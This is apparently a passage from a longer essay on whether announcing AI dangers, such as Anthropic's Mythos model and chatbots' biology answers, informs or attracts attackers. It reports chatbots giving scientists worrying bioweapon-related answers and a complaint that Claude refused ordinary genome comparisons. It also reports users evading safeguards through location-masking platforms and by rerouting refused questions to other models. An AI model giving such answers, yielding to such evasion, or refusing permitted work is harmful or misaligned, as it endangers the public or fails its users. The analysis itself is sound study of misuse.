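Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 paper, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic also announced a model that it considered too risky for general release, with much better evidence than there had been for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model, Claude Mythos Preview, as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

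Anthropic gave technical details only for flaws that maintainers had already patched. It published a digital fingerprint for many of the others, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the details before then. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access to the model, Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It had no plans to make the model generally available, but hoped to sell similar ones once it had better safeguards.

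Some people outside Anthropic agreed with the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote a post headlined *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Critics of GPT-2 had been able to argue that its dangers were hypothetical, but in this case the maintainers of OpenBSD had a real flaw to fix.

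Defenders had about two months with Mythos before the public got a restricted version, although maintainers needed far longer to fix the flaws it had found. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but passed risky questions about security and biology to an older model, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

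### One announcement, four audiences

Customers learned that Anthropic had a model to sell that was exceptionally good at programming. The announcement listed a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for partners who used up their free allowance. Investors could conclude that the company was ahead of its rivals. Officials read that such models threatened national security and that the United States and its allies therefore had to keep a decisive lead in AI, so the warning also gave them a reason to race.

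Attackers learned from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos that an AI model could find and exploit serious flaws largely by itself. Anyone who had given up on an earlier model now had a reason to try again. Anthropic also predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and published test scores comparing Mythos with its next-best model. An attacker could use the scores to estimate how far the models already on sale lagged behind Mythos. The announcement was closer to an idea hazard than a data hazard, because it did not explain how to get similar results from a public model.

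The most capable attackers probably learned little from the announcement. Anthropic had already described, in November 2025, a suspected state-sponsored group that was using Claude to carry out attacks with little human help. Software maintainers learned more, because many had not known that they would soon receive thousands of reports of flaws, or that attackers might find the same ones.

### Danger as a selling point

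Critics argue that talk of danger is advertising, because customers may infer that a model capable of endangering the world's computers can also handle office paperwork. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as frightening. Critics also complain that outsiders can't check the claims. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who accused Anthropic of saying "more stuff that cannot be verified" and journalists of repeating it without asking questions.

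Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that such warnings leave out the harm chatbots do now, for example through ordinary errors. She thinks Anthropic has neglected this harm and concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy. When the company weakened one of its safety commitments, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

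The timing of Anthropic's announcements gives critics further grounds for criticism. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the company published its September 2026 report on misuse while planning to sell shares to the public. In November the company raised about $81 billion in the largest such sale on record, according to the Associated Press.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two days before the September report, denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. In a post that Wain-Hobson quotes, he said that executives and senior researchers tone down their public statements and express more fear in private. Coxon was criticising his former employer, so he had little reason to help it sell anything.

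Talk of danger can also cost a company money. An anonymous biologist argued in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic's own warnings had helped cause the order that took Fable 5 off the market. The September report prompted similar demands. Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complained to Common Dreams that the country was relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

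Safeguards also drive away customers. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said Claude could refuse even to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of a news story in the journal Science. These costs make pure advertising a less likely explanation but don't rule out a commercial motive. A company may accept some lost sales to win the trust of banks and governments, and a large one may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

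A company's motive for announcing a danger does not settle whether its claim is true. The flaws that Mythos found were real whether or not Anthropic profited from announcing them. Claims about biology are harder to check. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else, but publishing everything needed to verify this could help such a person. Readers therefore have to judge such claims partly by what the company gives up.

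Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. The reader should update these odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the announcement if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of it if the model is harmless)

If companies lose nothing by announcing that a model is dangerous, they might do so only twice as often for dangerous models as for harmless ones. An announcement would then raise the odds that a model is dangerous from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If an announcement meant giving up most of a model's sales, few companies would bluff. If they made announcements ten times as often for dangerous models as for harmless ones, the odds would rise to 2.5, a probability of 71%. Attackers can make the same inference, so giving up sales may make the warning more convincing to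 them as well as to the banks it is meant to protect.

Whether an announcement makes misuse more likely is a separate question from why the company made it. Even a sincere warning can attract an attacker, and a hospital can be led to update its software by a cynical boast.

### What chatbots told biologists

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) took much of its material from scientists outside the companies' control. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who asked the newspaper to leave out a pathogen's name, had tested an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2025. Its answers disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. He kept the chatbot's name secret because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker. This protected the company from public pressure, but it also kept attackers from learning which product to try. The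 company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

Other scientists shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper. Kevin Esvelt, who had earlier helped to warn about mirror life, supplied several and identified the products as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He held back others that he considered too dangerous. He and his colleagues worried about helping attackers, but hoped that public scrutiny would make the companies improve their products.

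The story left out instructions but still conveyed ideas by mentioning some of the ways of spreading biological material that the chatbots had discussed. It also reported which company's latest model was worst at refusing dangerous questions. That comparison puts useful pressure on the company, but it also helps attackers choose which chatbot to try first. Reporters could have given it to the company first and published it once the company had fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws.

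The companies said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Google's experts judged some of Esvelt's examples harmless and already public, and a spokesperson said Google's newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said one of his examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act on it.

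Three months earlier, Amodei had written that biology was the AI risk that worried him most. This is compatible with Sanderford's reply, since he was writing about where the technology was heading and she was defending particular answers. But a company has a commercial reason to take both positions, because general warnings of danger make its product sound powerful and a newspaper report of a dangerous answer makes it look poorly safeguarded.

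The newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the proposed strategies creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find making a virus easier than turning it into a weapon. Others doubted that amateurs could follow the instructions. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people using AI.

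Headlines often omit this distinction between amateurs and experts. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that coverage of AI gave the impression that any malicious person could now obtain a sophisticated biological weapon. Leitenberg made much the same complaint about anthrax.

### Anthropic's five cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases of scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Three concerned viruses and two concerned venoms or toxins.

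In the first, Claude's safety filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, could spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. They reached Claude through a platform that disguised users' locations, and its developers later began using a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

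In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Because of filters on stronger models, the researcher could use only two of the weakest, which Anthropic thought had provided mostly clerical help. In the third, the much more capable Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The other two researchers worked on state-supported projects with medical aims, and one of them told Claude to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports.

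Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and the exact agents and techniques. It did not claim that anyone had intended harm, and it feared that identifying the scientists could endanger them. It concluded that states of concern were supporting research with both peaceful and harmful uses and that the researchers routinely evaded its controls, but that the cases did not show an imminent biological threat aided by Claude.

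Some people who had read the report before publication went further. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biodefence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought they supported fears that bad actors were covertly seeking such help. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, however, said the company did not know whether anyone meant the chikungunya research for a weapon.

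Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases could not establish any link to a weapons programme. All the pathogens already threaten public health somewhere, and armies study diseases to protect their soldiers. He would want to know about each scientist's publications, institution and funding. Andersen thought many of the experiments, and perhaps all, were basic research. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have done everything in the cases without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people.

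Wain-Hobson accused colleagues of playing the cases down, arguing that conscientious researchers do not hide their identities and get around safeguards. But Claude is unavailable in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, even if their aims are innocent. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help as researchers in America and Europe. Sending refused questions to another model is a little more suspicious, but Andersen's experience with Ebola suggests why an honest virologist might do that too.

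The secrecy that protects these scientists also prevents anyone from settling the argument. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, has noted that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes, while Russia and China accuse the United States. The secrecy may also have avoided adding to these accusations, since naming a country on such ambiguous evidence could have given a rival another excuse to cheat.

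The report also described the kinds of work Claude's filters were not designed to stop. Anthropic needed to explain this to support its main recommendation, that the most advanced biological abilities be reserved for verified users because a filter can't detect a scientist's intent. The people behind the chikungunya platform had already tested what Claude would refuse, so they learned little. A newcomer would learn more, but would also learn that Anthropic investigates suspicious accounts and shares information with the authorities. That might deter a cautious attacker, or send them to a model whose maker can't see what they ask.

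Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for publishing the cases but objected that the law had not required it to look for them. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins colleague who has advised Anthropic, wants companies to keep disclosing real incidents, although she thinks people may be overestimating how much current models could help an attacker.

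Anthropic's five cases are a poor test of what security experts fear most, because all of them involved working scientists. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, surveyed more than 100 such experts that month, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within three years. Their main concern was that it would help less skilled people and states.

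### Whether publicity brought attackers to AI

Attackers had practical reasons to use Claude. According to Anthropic, individuals were running hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A Russian espionage group used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Neither the individuals nor the group would have needed a frightening news story to see that AI could save them work.

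In November 2025 Anthropic publicised an automated method of attack, and by September 2026 it had found the method in use among every type of attacker it investigated. Anthropic did not attribute the spread to its disclosure. The timing alone can't show whether the disclosure contributed, because anyone could download free attack software that worked in much the same way, and AI models had improved in the meantime.

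Anthropic's misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved older or weaker models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is only weak evidence that warnings don't draw attackers to the models that sound most dangerous, because attackers may have wanted those models and failed to get them. Fable 5 was on general sale for about two of those nine months, Mythos was never generally available, and both had strict safeguards.

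A microwave weapon for disabling drone swarms is a better example of publicity attracting a hostile reader. Days after the weapon was publicly disclosed, a writer of Chinese defence intelligence briefings asked Claude about it, wanting to identify its supplier, copy it and find ways to counter it. This shows how quickly a rival state may examine a newly announced weapon, although following such news was the writer's job.

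Reports about violent offenders who used AI mostly describe what they asked it. Federal prosecutors alleged in 2025 that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California had used an AI chat program to research explosives. In January of that year, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT questions. In India, police accused a doctor of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State, and an investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he sought was already available online.

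None of these accounts quotes an offender saying that a warning or announcement led him to AI, whereas Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by 2025, so the men may have asked one about explosives or poisons simply because they asked it about everything else.

The forum discussions after GPT-2 are still closer to direct evidence, and they suggest that publicity attracted people who lacked the skill to do much with the model. That is less reassuring in 2026, because models can now supply much of that skill, at least for hacking.

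AI companies could use records they already keep to investigate whether publicity attracts attackers. If it does, dangerous requests should rise after a widely reported warning, and rise more in countries where the story received more coverage. Many of the extra requests would come from journalists and curious readers, so investigators would need to look at who kept trying after a refusal.
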